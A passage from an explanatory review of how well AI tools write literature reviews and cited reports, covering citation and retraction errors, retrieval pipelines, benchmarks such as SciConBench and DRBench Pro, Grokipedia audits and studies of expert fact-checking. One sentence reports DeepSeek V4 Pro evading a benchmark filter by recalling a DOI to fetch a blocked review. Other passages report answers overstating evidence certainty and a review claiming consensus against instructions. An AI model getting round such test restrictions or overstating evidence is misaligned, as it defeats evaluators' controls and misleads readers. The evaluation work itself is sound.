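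Tools also make mistakes when they are given the articles. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM all 102 articles, and the tools recognised the 18 that discuss the plume in substance. But they also put between 40% and 79% of the other 84, which only mention it in passing, in that category, which would exaggerate how much research exists. When the tools wrote reviews from the articles, two experts rated the reviews higher for accuracy than for insight. One review claimed "absolute consensus", although the tools had been told not to claim consensus unless the articles demonstrated it.

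Another described the plume as a warm, moist layer. In the original 1968 definition, the plume is warm, *dry* air above a moist layer. Several of the articles make the same error, so checking the sentence against them would not reveal it.

In *LLMs for Academic Workflows*, Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby (2026) had two specialists grade twenty AI-written reviews on education. One review, on ethics and algorithmic bias, cited nothing by Wayne Holmes or Ryan Baker, two leading researchers on the subject, but included a paper about the computer game StarCraft. Holmes's and Baker's papers may never have reached the model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received only open-access search results. One of the graders' co-authors works for a company that sells a literature review tool.

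Omissions do the most harm when they all favour one conclusion. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, point out that finding a supporting document early can lead a model to search for similar ones and stop before it finds any counterevidence. They gave two small models 200 medical questions, each with a fixed set of studies scored from −1 (against) to 1 (for). Putting the supporting studies first instead of the opposing ones changed the average score of the studies the models read by 0.24. People who opened only the first few results would also be affected, but they may know that they stopped early, while someone who receives a finished report usually doesn't know that the model did.

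Some counterevidence never appears in print. Suppose that 6 of 20 trials find that a treatment works, and journals publish all 6 but only 4 of the others. A faithful summary of the published trials would then report success in 6 out of 10 instead of 6 out of 20. Experts who combine studies learn to correct for this, but *Generics in science communication* warns that models may not. Selective citation makes the problem worse. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (2025) refers to a study that found medical papers favour statistically significant results in their citations.

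### Credit for the wrong people

Background sections often say who had an idea first. The closest figure to an error rate for these statements comes from the medical studies, in which 5.3% of quotations were secondary, meaning that the paper cited a work, such as a review, that had taken the claim from another source. The cited work then gets credit for other people's data, and readers may also get the date wrong.

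Toby Carlson and Frank Ludlam described the mechanism of the Spanish plume in 1968, but a 1986 article by Morris made the name popular. A model that looked for the earliest prominent use of the name could therefore credit Morris with the discovery. A model can also misattribute a single sentence. NotebookLM presented one as a quotation from a 2024 article, but it came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

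### Retracted papers cited as sound

Journals retract papers whose findings are no longer considered reliable, but the text usually remains available. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. Without internet access, the models classified 82% to 88% of the articles as not retracted. When a model recognised a retraction, the reason it gave was often wrong. The same test on 34,070 valid articles produced only 28 false alarms.

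One likely explanation is that training data can include a retracted paper without any mention of its retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports a search for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of research papers for training language models. The search found about a third of them. In a sample of 145 of those found, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection.

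People also keep citing retracted work. Of 397 retracted papers in another sample, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. This figure doesn't measure how many of the later papers relied on the findings, because some may have cited the retracted work as a warning. An attempt to check this failed, mainly because publishers' websites blocked the software.

### Four errors in one paragraph

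The following background paragraph and the studies in it are invented.

> Evening exercise helps people fall asleep faster. Ortega (2019) was the first to propose it as a treatment for insomnia and showed that it works. Lindqvist (2021) confirmed the benefit in shift workers. The evidence is consistent across trials.

Suppose that the literature contains these facts:

- **Overbroad claim:** Ortega tested only adults over 65 with insomnia, so "people" is too general.
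- **Wrong credit:** Ortega's introduction says that Brandt proposed the treatment in 1987.
- **Retracted source:** The journal retracted Lindqvist's paper in 2023 because nobody could verify the data.
- **Missing negative results:** Two trials in younger adults found no effect.

A reference checker would find nothing wrong, because both papers exist. A reviewer would find the overbroad claim and the wrong credit by reading Ortega's paper, and the retraction by looking up Lindqvist's. To notice the missing trials, the reviewer would have to know about them already or search for work the paragraph does not cite.

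## What search and document retrieval change

Someone who suspects that a background paragraph leaves out relevant trials can search for them, and so can a model. With retrieval, a model can report a fact that its training text barely mentions or that nobody had published when training ended. It can also copy a reference from a database instead of filling each field with a likely value. But the model usually chooses what to search for, which results to rely on and how to combine them, and it can get any of these wrong.

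### From a question to a cited answer

*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) describes a fairly typical system for answering questions about a collection of papers. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) Before anyone asks a question, software splits the papers into passages of about 512 tokens, and a model adds a note on the context of each one. The system then rephrases each question in several ways and searches for passages with similar words or meaning. A ranking program keeps the best five. The system checks these passages, and the model writes an answer from them.

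The table shows what could go wrong if someone asked such a system, or one that searches the web, whether evening exercise helps with insomnia.

| Step | What the system does | An error it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Turns the question into search terms | "Exercise" misses papers that write "physical activity" |
| Search | Finds the closest matches in an index | A trial behind a paywall never appears |
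| Selection | Keeps a few of the results | An old trial pushes out a newer, larger one |
| Reading | Takes passages or summaries from each document | The passage omits that everyone in the trial was over 65 |
| Writing | Combines the passages into an answer | "May help" becomes "helps" |
| Citing | Attaches a source to each claim | The link leads to a paper that supports the sentence before |

Small error rates add up over several steps. If each of the six steps independently went right 95% of the time, all six would go right only 74% of the time.

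Deep research systems, which write long cited reports, repeat the steps many times. Jung and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-deep-research made 11 to 15 searches and page visits per question. A later query can find what an earlier one missed, but mistakes can also get worse if early results steer later searches. A system may also search a lot but read little. DR Tulu, a small open research model, made 93% of its tool calls to a search that returns short extracts from papers, and it almost never opened a full page.

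### Which gaps in coverage retrieval closes

Retrieval helps most with single facts and references. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the PopQA questions, found that retrieved passages improved answers most on little-known subjects. On well-known subjects, large models often did as well from memory, and a misleading passage could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

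*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) gives similar evidence for references. The system searches 45 million open-access papers and cites the passages it uses. In the team's tests, GPT-4o without search fabricated 78% to 90% of its citations, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. Specialists preferred OpenScholar's answers to expert-written ones 51% of the time when it ran on a small model and 70% when it ran on GPT-4o, compared with 32% for GPT-4o alone. The specialists were comparing whole answers, so these figures don't show how many individual claims were right.

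With search, some of the difficulty of explaining a rare topic comes from the documents instead of the model's weights. School dropout prevention in rural areas, for example, has 32 catalogued works. A search engine can return all 32 even if the training text rarely mentioned them, so the model is less likely to invent any. But with so few works, there may be no review that summarizes them and no later study that corrects an early mistake. Some of the evidence may be in local reports that no database lists. The works may also use different terms for the same thing, which makes them harder to find.

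The model still needs background knowledge to judge what it finds. If it has learned only the database meaning of "consistency", it may search for the wrong papers on the CAP theorem and not notice. If several articles repeat the same wrong definition, as they do for the Spanish plume, retrieval supplies the error along with a citation. If the results lack a well-known opposing study, a specialist would notice, but a model that knows little about the field has no reason to look for one.

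### Medical questions with the published answer blocked

A model can also appear to weigh the evidence when it has only found someone else's summary of it. Jung and colleagues designed SciConBench to distinguish weighing evidence from finding a summary. Its more than 9,200 questions come from Cochrane's systematic reviews. A model turned each review's stated objectives into a question, and the review's conclusions serve as the reference answer. The main experiment used 268 reviews published after the original models' training data ended.

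The models could search Google, open web pages and search open-access papers. In the "clean-room" condition, software removed Cochrane's own pages, other results that named Cochrane or the review, and search results newer than the review. DeepSeek V4 Pro still got past the filter once by recalling a review's DOI and using it to fetch the article from another database. The team then closed this loophole.

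The scoring labels every claim in an answer as supported by the review, contradicted by it or neither. Precision includes an extra penalty for contradictions:

precision = (supported claims ÷ all claims) × (1 − contradicted claims ÷ all claims)

If an answer makes 30 claims, of which the review supports 15 and contradicts 3, its precision is 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. A contradicted claim lowers precision more than one that the review does not mention. For recall, the needed facts are the claims in the review's conclusions. The table gives the average F1 for eight of the twelve systems in the first rounds of testing. Dashes mark systems that always search.

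| System | No search | Search | Search with the review blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.316 | 0.445 | 0.326 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |

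Blocking the review lowered every system's score, by between 0.020 and 0.172. The best score that remained was 0.337.

The first and last columns show how much search helped when the review was blocked. Seven models, including two that are not in the table, ran under all three conditions. With the review blocked, their scores ranged from 0.045 below to 0.022 above their scores without search, and the average difference was close to zero. On this test, search seems to have helped mainly by leading models to the finished review. The average difference may also be small because the filter removed some legitimate material, or because the models remembered earlier versions of the reviews, which Cochrane updates from time to time.

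A model that finds a good review should use it, so the middle column is the better guide for questions a review has already answered. The last column is more relevant to niche topics, which are less likely to have a review. This fits the PopQA result if the two tests measure different things. Retrieval helps a great deal with a rare fact that a document states outright, but much less with a conclusion nobody has written down yet.

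One newer model does somewhat better. In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven models on 185 recent reviews, again with the reviews blocked. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.411, and the other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Some of the reviews differed from those in the earlier round, but Kimi K3 scored about the same in both rounds (0.308 and 0.323), so GPT-6.1-Sol's lead over the earlier models probably reflects real progress. Claude Fable 5.2 was released after this round.

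To see where answers went wrong, the team read 20 randomly chosen records of models at work. Six contained a mistake in finding or selecting sources, such as choosing an older study over a newer and better one, and eighteen contained a mistake in writing the answer. Some answers presented "very uncertain" evidence as showing that a treatment works, even when the model had retrieved the Cochrane review itself. Others gave precise effect sizes that none of the retrieved sources contained. Twenty records are too few for exact rates, but better search alone would probably not fix most of these answers.

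The team also put the 268 questions to three consumer tools without blocking anything. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522, while Google's AI Overview scored 0.384 and its AI Mode 0.361. For each tool, between 51% and 59% of answers contained at least one claim that contradicted the review.

### What a low score means

With access to the review blocked, o3-deep-research made claims that the review supported in 45.0% of cases, contradicted in 6.3%, and neither supported nor contradicted in 48.7%. Some claims in the last group may be wrong, but others may be true statements about something the review did not cover, so an F1 of 0.337 does not mean that two thirds of the claims are false. The automatic judge also works from texts such as the abstract and the plain-language summary, so it can miss support that appears only in the full review.

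This affects long answers most. The authors' conclusions contain about 11 claims on average, whereas GPT-5.1 made about 53 per answer. Across systems, longer answers had higher recall and lower precision. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest recall of the seven newer models (0.481) and the lowest precision (0.264). As a result, its F1 was barely above that of the much older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its low score may reflect the length of its answers more than its understanding of the evidence.

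Contradictions are more serious. The 6.3% amounts to about two claims per answer from o3-deep-research, and 73% of its answers contained at least one. Even these labels are open to dispute. In one published example of a reversed finding, about bleeding in the brain, the model wrote that large trials found no statistically significant benefit from early open surgery, while the review concluded that surgery to remove the clot "may" improve recovery and reduce deaths. Both statements could be true, because early open surgery is only one kind of clot removal and an effect can be possible without being statistically significant.

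In another example, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "high-quality evidence" shows that the DASH diet, which emphasises fruit, vegetables and low-fat dairy products, prevents cardiovascular disease better than ordinary diets. The review rated the evidence as low to very low in certainty and called the effect inconclusive. This contradiction is harder to excuse because a difference in scope can't explain it.

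No second group of experts answered the questions independently, so the score a competent human would get is unknown. When Jung and colleagues scored 100 of the reviews' own conclusions, these reached 0.95, which shows that the scoring takes few points from an answer that matches the review. Another team of specialists could still score much lower, since they might stress other outcomes or include other trials. Even the two doctors who labelled claims for the study agreed only moderately on which ones a review supported. F1 on this test is therefore a poor estimate of how much of an answer is true. The overstated certainty that Jung and colleagues found in individual answers is better evidence of a real problem.

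### How much depends on the search set-up

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, measured how much of a subject a research report covers. They started from 48 Wikipedia articles and followed links for up to three steps to build a tree of related topics around each. The agent sees only a general research question. A judge model then checks its report against about 300 hidden items, each of which asks whether the report covers one relationship from the tree. Breadth measures how well the report covers the main branches, and depth measures how far it follows chains of related facts within them. For each report:

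overall coverage = √(breadth × depth)

Claude Opus 5 scored highest of 16 agents, averaging 57.0% over 144 tasks, followed by Grok 4.5 with 51.0% and o3-deep-research with 49.5%. False statements don't lower the score, so it measures only coverage. A low score is not necessarily a fault, since few readers would want all 300 relationships in one report.

Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% on the test with its own web search and 47.9% with a fixed research procedure that searched a saved copy of Wikipedia. This gap is larger than the one between Claude Opus 5 and o3-deep-research. The second setup had an obvious advantage because the hidden items came from Wikipedia, and the research procedures also differed. Still, the result is a reason not to treat any such score as a property of the model alone.

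Cochran tested whether it helps to have a model organise the sources in advance. Claude Opus 4.7 turned 24 papers on AI ethics and law, climate science and precision medicine into a small wiki of linked pages, then browsed the wiki to answer 13 questions. It also answered them with ordinary retrieval, and two other models scored the answers without being told which system had produced them. Cochran registered three predictions, but the wiki run began 77 minutes before the registration took effect.

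- **Better synthesis:** The wiki was much better at connecting findings from different papers. Its advantage in organising the answer was smaller than predicted.
- **No loss on simple questions from ordinary retrieval:** Ordinary retrieval was at least as well grounded in the sources on questions about single facts, but one of the two judges disagreed.
- **Cheaper questions from the wiki:** This was wrong. The wiki took roughly a hundred times as many tokens to build and then used about 21 times as many per question, so it could never pay for itself.

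A small change to ordinary retrieval, breaking each question into parts and searching for each part separately, closed about 94% of the gap with the wiki on questions that combined several papers. It still used fewer tokens than the wiki. These figures are imprecise because there were only 13 questions, but a comparison with only basic retrieval would have made the wiki look far more useful than it was.

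The scores also depended on which model judged the answers. The two judges gave similar rankings for how well answers connected papers (a rank correlation of 0.81), which the instructions defined in countable terms, but their rankings for how well answers stuck to their sources were almost unrelated (0.04). Cochran therefore asked two people to check 100 cited claims. Both found that the cited text fully supported 78% of the claims from ordinary retrieval, even though the system drew on a closed set of 24 suitable papers. For claims from the wiki, one annotator found 78% and the other 86%.

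### An encyclopedia written by a model

Grokipedia is a model-written wiki on a much larger scale. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, with about 885,000 articles. xAI's model, Grok, writes the articles and chooses their sources, and readers can only suggest changes.

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia within days of its launch. A notice on 56% of the articles attributed the text to Wikipedia. These articles had an average similarity of 0.90 to their Wikipedia counterparts, compared with 0.77 for the rest. The scores measure similarity in meaning rather than the share of copied words, but some passages were identical. An article on an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's error "Commissioned on 1996", even though it carried no notice. So at launch, much of Grokipedia's content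 came from Wikipedia's human editors. Trinity College Dublin reports that a later comparison of nearly 18,000 heavily edited articles also found many that closely resembled Wikipedia, and a substantial group that differed markedly in style, sources and political leaning.

The articles without a notice were much longer than Wikipedia's, with a median of 4.6 times as much outline structure. Of these articles, 11.7% cited at least one site that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia also contained 1,050 links to conversations with Grok, and retrieval can't correct a model's errors if the documents it finds are the model's own output. In one of these conversations, a user had asked for "some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and Grok described its findings as partly speculative. Grokipedia then repeated a claim from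 that conversation and cited the conversation as its source.

By September 2026, the differences looked smaller in some respects. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026) compared 1,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently revised articles with their Grokipedia versions. The Grokipedia versions were only 16% longer on average and had fewer citations (258 against 337). The launch audit, which covered the whole site, had found that Grokipedia had about twice as many sources. Much of this discrepancy is probably due to the samples, since Wikipedia's most revised articles are already long and heavily referenced.

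Scholarly works made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations in this sample and about 10% of Grokipedia's. In science and technology articles, the shares were 35% for Wikipedia and 25% for Grokipedia, while company publications made up 11% and 19%. Wikipedia often cites scholarly books by page number or through Google Books, and a count of academic websites leaves those citations out. This may explain why the launch audit appears to show the opposite pattern, with 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites and only two among Wikipedia's.

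An encyclopedia that a model wrote from search results also goes out of date unless the model searches again. Techdirt reported in August 2026, citing the website Lawfare, that Grokipedia had stopped accepting updates in April. Suggestions to add SpaceX's June stock market launch were still waiting for review, even though ordinary news coverage would have confirmed it.

The large audits of Grokipedia did not measure its accuracy. Triedman and Mantzarlis leave checking claims against their citations to future work, and Mehdizadeh and colleagues stress that their categories describe types of source, not quality. Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, examined 1,614 biographies of politicians for political slant. The more conservative the politician, the more conservative the article's author seemed, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as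 on Wikipedia. An article can be slanted without containing a false statement, so this result does not show whether Grokipedia is accurate.

Journalists have looked for errors more directly. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia entries were often copied from Wikipedia and tended to be unreliable where they differed from it. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, nevertheless credits the site with finding details in obscure corners of the internet, something we would expect retrieval to do well. A collection of errors does not give an error rate. Estimating one would require people to check random claims from both encyclopedias without knowing which encyclopedia each came from, and no published audit seems to have done this.

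## How well experts find errors, and which review structures help

A blind comparison of two encyclopedias would work only if the reviewers could tell true claims from false ones. Researchers usually treat an expert's verdict as the correct answer. A few have tested this ability by mixing in claims or scores they already knew to be right or wrong.

### Specialists working alone

For DeepFact, Huang and colleagues had doctoral students check deep research reports in their own specialties, which included control theory, public health and environmental engineering. Each student had published in the area and wrote six research questions about it. Three deep research systems answered the questions, and the student chose the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. They judged about 40 sentences per report without seeing any model's verdict. A sentence counted as supported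 only if every part of it was supported.

Roughly a quarter of the sentences were seeded claims, for which the researchers knew the right verdict. The students knew that some sentences were tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but not which ones. The researchers made false claims by altering real sentences from reports. They then only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error, which is much easier than checking an unfamiliar claim. For true claims, they chose sentences that cited a source for a narrow point, such as one statistic. A model checked that the source supported each sentence, and a person confirmed it.

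The alterations imitated mistakes that the team had seen deep research systems make. They catalogued 22 types of error across three stages of research. The table gives one seeded claim from each stage, slightly simplified.

| Stage | Typical errors | Original | Seeded version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | Invented, misattributed or outdated sources; missing counterevidence | Guo's study is about genes that spread antibiotic resistance, and Forsberg's is about less mobile ones | The two studies have changed places |
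| Analysing it | Wrong numbers, swapped terms, correlation reported as causation | About one resistance gene per 1,000 soil bacteria | One per 300 |
| Generalising from it | Dropped conditions, claims beyond the group studied, certainty from one small study | Perseverance is among the factors associated with better listening scores | Perseverance is the primary factor, and motivation and age have little influence |

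The students got 60.8% of the seeded claims right, or 87 of 143, although they had reported high confidence in their verdicts.

This figure is easy to misread because 120 of the seeded claims were false and only 23 were true, so a reviewer who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. If the students accepted all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 false ones, or 53%. If they rejected all 23, they caught 87 of the false ones, or 73%. The lower figure is probably closer, since the true claims were chosen to be easy to confirm. In that case, the students missed almost half of the errors planted in their own fields.

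The same students would probably do better on an ordinary report. Of the unaltered test claims, 27% were unsupported. Someone who accepts 90% of true claims and catches 55% of false ones would score 61% on the seeded claims but 81% on the unaltered ones. The study therefore doesn't show that experts are right about 60% of the time in general.

The sample was also small, since fifteen reports at three per person implies only five students. Checking a difficult claim can take hours, so the students might have caught more errors with more time. The seeded claims seem sound. When the researchers later revealed how they had made them, the students agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts, though people may agree more readily once they have seen the answer. The study supports the limited conclusion that one specialist checking a long report once will miss many errors of the kind that models make.

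Expertise was also narrow. In a pilot, a specialist in reinforcement learning for language models was slower and less accurate on a report about retrieval, a neighbouring topic. Reviewers' concentration declined over long sessions. Senior researchers often had a broader view of the field but were less familiar with the details of recent papers, so the team recruited students.

In the study by Jung and colleagues, two doctors only had to compare each claim with a Cochrane review, which took about six minutes per claim on average. At that rate, checking one GPT-5.1 answer of about 53 claims would take more than five hours. DeepFact's reviewers had to look for evidence in the wider literature, so building it took over 400 hours for 944 sentences, or at least 25 minutes per sentence over all rounds of review.

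The doctors agreed on 69% of the claims they labelled for precision and 83% of those they labelled for recall, where they judged whether a model's answer covered a claim from the review. Recall had two possible labels instead of three, which makes chance agreement more likely, but agreement was still higher for recall after correcting for chance with Cohen's kappa (0.66 against 0.52). If every claim has one correct label, two doctors who disagree cannot both be right, so 69% agreement means their average accuracy on precision was at most 85%. Jung and colleagues point out that experts can also disagree for legitimate reasons, in which case there may be no single correct label.

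### A list of errors to look for

Experts may miss errors because they don't think to look for them. At NASA's Langley Research Center, Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested whether a list of error types would help experts find more. They derived the list from 68 answers a retrieval system gave about papers by two scientists on the team. They then recruited ten other scientists with 10 to 45 years of research experience, who each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions about them. In a two-hour session, the scientists commented freely on the system's answers, then reviewed them again using a list of questions, such as whether every table mentioned in the answer exists.

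The team sorted the errors into seven categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | The system reported differences of up to 16% between results, but in the paper they ranged from 1% to 14% |
| Hallucination | It expanded "BVI" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction" |
| Incomplete answer | It listed the limitations of a satellite model but left out the main one, that the number of combinations grows exponentially |
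| Misread question | Asked how diffractive optics are made, it described their properties and uses |
| Poor synthesis | It described a theme of "all three papers" when there were four, using content found only in the fourth |
| Formatting problem | It referred to points A and B without defining them |
| System failure | It stated that a paper gave no numerical results, although they were in a table on page 8 |

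One hallucination can spoil a whole explanation. When asked about helicopter noise, the system expanded an acronym wrongly and then discussed the wrong type of sound source. The explanation was internally consistent and might have convinced an outsider, but the scientist saw the problem at once.

Without the list, the scientists were good at noticing errors in the science. All ten found a misinterpretation of their paper, and eight found an answer that missed the main point. The list added at most one person to either count. It helped much more with false citation details, such as wrong authors or journals. According to the study's table, one scientist noticed these unprompted and eight did with the list. The study's text names only five who did with the list, so the exact gain is uncertain. The scientist who noticed unprompted did so by chance, after seeing mistakes in their own name.

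The scientists always worked without the list first, so some of the gain may come from reading the answers a second time. Tiredness may have reduced the gain, since they found the list exhausting. The study also counts how many people noticed each kind of error, not what share of the errors they found, so it cannot show how many they missed. The answers came from Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model from 2023, and its error rates don't apply to current systems. The scientists' habits are more likely to apply. They knew these papers better than anyone, and they checked the science carefully but accepted the references without checking them. The list therefore helped most clearly with checking references, and software can do most of that work, which is a reason to give experts a shorter list.

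### Choosing between two verdicts

A list tells reviewers where to look but gives them no evidence. In an audit, an expert compares two verdicts on the same claim, each with its reasons. Huang and colleagues organised this as a loop:

1. An expert judges each claim alone, which gives the current verdict.
2. An AI agent searches the literature and produces its own verdict and reasons.
3. Where the two verdicts differ, the expert compares the evidence and switches only if the agent's case is stronger.
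4. The accepted changes become the current verdicts, and a new agent challenges them in the next round.

The experts did not know how good each agent was, and the instructions warned them that both sides could be wrong. The next table shows the results for the 621 test claims, including the 143 seeded ones.

| Round | Agent | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Seeded claims right |
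|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | about 86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The final score is 130 of 143 (91%), which is better than the 84% for rejecting every claim. The experts therefore caught at least 107 of the 120 false claims (89%), compared with between 53% and 73% when they worked alone. They could also have become too suspicious and rejected up to 13 of the 23 true claims, but they probably didn't reject many, because the last agent accepted 92% of the claims that the finished benchmark labels as supported.

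The seeded claims also show how the experts and the first agent combined. These are the published percentages converted back into numbers of claims:

| Expert alone | Agent | Expert after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

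After the audit, the experts were right on 115 claims, more than the 87 they got right alone or the 104 the agent got right alone.

The last row shows the method's main weakness. When the expert and the agent make the same mistake, there is no dispute to settle, so the mistake stays. These 16 claims made up more than half of the 28 errors left after the first audit. A different agent can challenge them later, which probably explains much of the improvement in the following rounds.

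In one of DeepFact's published examples, a human reviewer caught an error that the agent had missed. A report stated that some researchers had proposed training special models to grade long texts. The agent accepted this sentence because it found a paper that described an earlier study that way. The reviewer checked the earlier study itself and found that it had used existing models as graders, without training any.

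The study had no control group that judged the claims again without an agent, so some of the rise may come from judging them a second time.

### Whether experts defer to persuasive explanations

Accuracy could also have risen because the experts copied agents that kept getting better. The first audit is good evidence against pure copying, which would have given 104 correct verdicts instead of 115. When the expert and the agent disagreed, the expert switched in 32 of the 40 cases where the agent was right (80%) and in 4 of the 23 where it was wrong (17%). Huang and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that required a second AI agent to approve each change. Accuracy hardly changed, at 88% instead of 86% after the second audit and 90.2% instead of 90.9% after the third. If the experts had accepted many bad changes, a second opinion should have helped more.

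However, the breakdown of disputes comes from the weakest of the three agents. A stronger agent is wrong less often, but its mistakes may be harder to spot, and several experiments show that people trust machine advice too much.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and still fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

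*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People judged better when the researchers changed the wording to reflect how confident the model was. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points but their confidence by far more.

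The content of an explanation seems to matter as well as its length. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) summarises work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw neither an explanation nor sources agreed with 78% of wrong answers and 67% of right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, so this does not show that people generally prefer false answers.

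The best evidence for audits comes from *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking. The explanations in the study identified the relevant parts of the evidence and showed how they led to the verdict. People who saw these explanations did not follow wrong advice more often than people who saw none. The participants were crowdworkers, and selectively chosen evidence could still be very persuasive, according to the study.

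DeepFact's agents gave reasons of this kind, based on documents they had retrieved. The experts had also recorded their own verdicts first and knew that hidden tests would affect their pay. The radiologists had only a suggested category and no evidence to examine. These differences probably explain why DeepFact's experts resisted most of the first agent's mistakes. In everyday use, busy reviewers may resist fewer mistakes because they see the AI's verdict first and lose nothing by agreeing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer more as advice gets harder to check, and claims in deep research reports are very hard to check.

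A review team can measure how much it defers to AI by planting wrong AI verdicts among the real ones. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel*, where they also tested a rubric.

### Criteria written in advance

A rubric is a set of criteria that reviewers agree on before they see the material. In the EduPanel study, twelve experts with teaching experience scored twelve teaching videos in physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. They gave each video 1 to 5 points on each of ten criteria, including factual accuracy, coverage of the topic and suitable vocabulary. They scored the videos alone first, then saw an AI judge's score and reasons for each criterion, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own score.

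The researchers replaced some of the AI scores with ones that were at least two points off, and 26 of these planted errors were usable. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. They disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the planted scores two points off and 55% of those four points off. Experts may catch fewer errors in practice, because the researchers excluded errors that an expert could not verify from the video.

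The experts seldom adopted the planted errors they missed. They changed only 21% of their ratings where the AI score was a planted error, and 17% where it was correct. Experts keeping their own scores even when the AI is right is therefore a greater danger in such a review than experts copying the AI's mistakes.

Working alone with a shared rubric, the experts agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38), partly because criteria such as pacing are matters of taste. Alpha rose to 0.50 after they saw the AI's scores. Dong and colleagues regard this as a benefit, but showing everyone the same score would bring their ratings closer even if the score were wrong.

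Accuracy is a better test, and it improved a little. The experts' average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but one researcher had set those scores with the help of the AI's comments, which favours the AI. Against scores based only on the human ratings, the distance fell by 0.05 to 0.10 points. As in the DeepFact and NASA studies, no group simply repeated the task.

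All twelve experts missed an error in a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. The video placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, but the copying happens earlier, before the division begins. The AI judge caught the error, while the experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The rubric included factual accuracy, but experts needed to know when DNA is copied to apply that criterion here.

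A rubric can list the specific facts that reviewers should check for. Reviewers who had to check that the video places DNA copying before meiosis would have caught the error without being biologists. In the invented paragraph about evening exercise, a criterion requiring the results of trials in younger adults would have exposed the two missing studies. The specialist contributes earlier, when the rubric is written, and many reviewers can then apply that knowledge to many texts. But the criteria can only cover errors that the specialist expects.

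### Two reviewers and an adjudicator

Jung and colleagues used a more traditional arrangement to create reference labels for testing their automatic judge. They wrote guidelines, had two doctors label the claims independently over several rounds, and had a third settle disagreements. The first two agreed on 69% of claims, so about three in ten needed the third doctor. If that doctor also took six minutes per claim, the procedure would take about 14 minutes of doctors' time per claim on average.

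A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 45% of false claims. If their misses are independent, both will miss about 20% of the false claims, and the adjudicator will never see those because the reviewers don't disagree about them. If they miss exactly the same claims, the second reviewer catches nothing new. Two people with similar training may well miss the same errors, and any two of the twelve experts would have missed the meiosis error.

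The reviewers must also work separately. In DeepFact's pilot, second reviewers with a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first reviewer, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. A niche topic may not have a second person with the right expertise.

An AI agent can replace the second reviewer if its errors differ enough from the expert's. In DeepFact's first audit, the agent was right on 40 of the 56 seeded claims the experts had got wrong (71%) and 64 of the 87 they had got right (74%). Its accuracy was almost the same in both groups, so its mistakes on these claims were nearly independent of theirs. No comparable figure exists for pairs of human specialists, and no published study seems to have tested an audit, a rubric and double review on the same set of claims.

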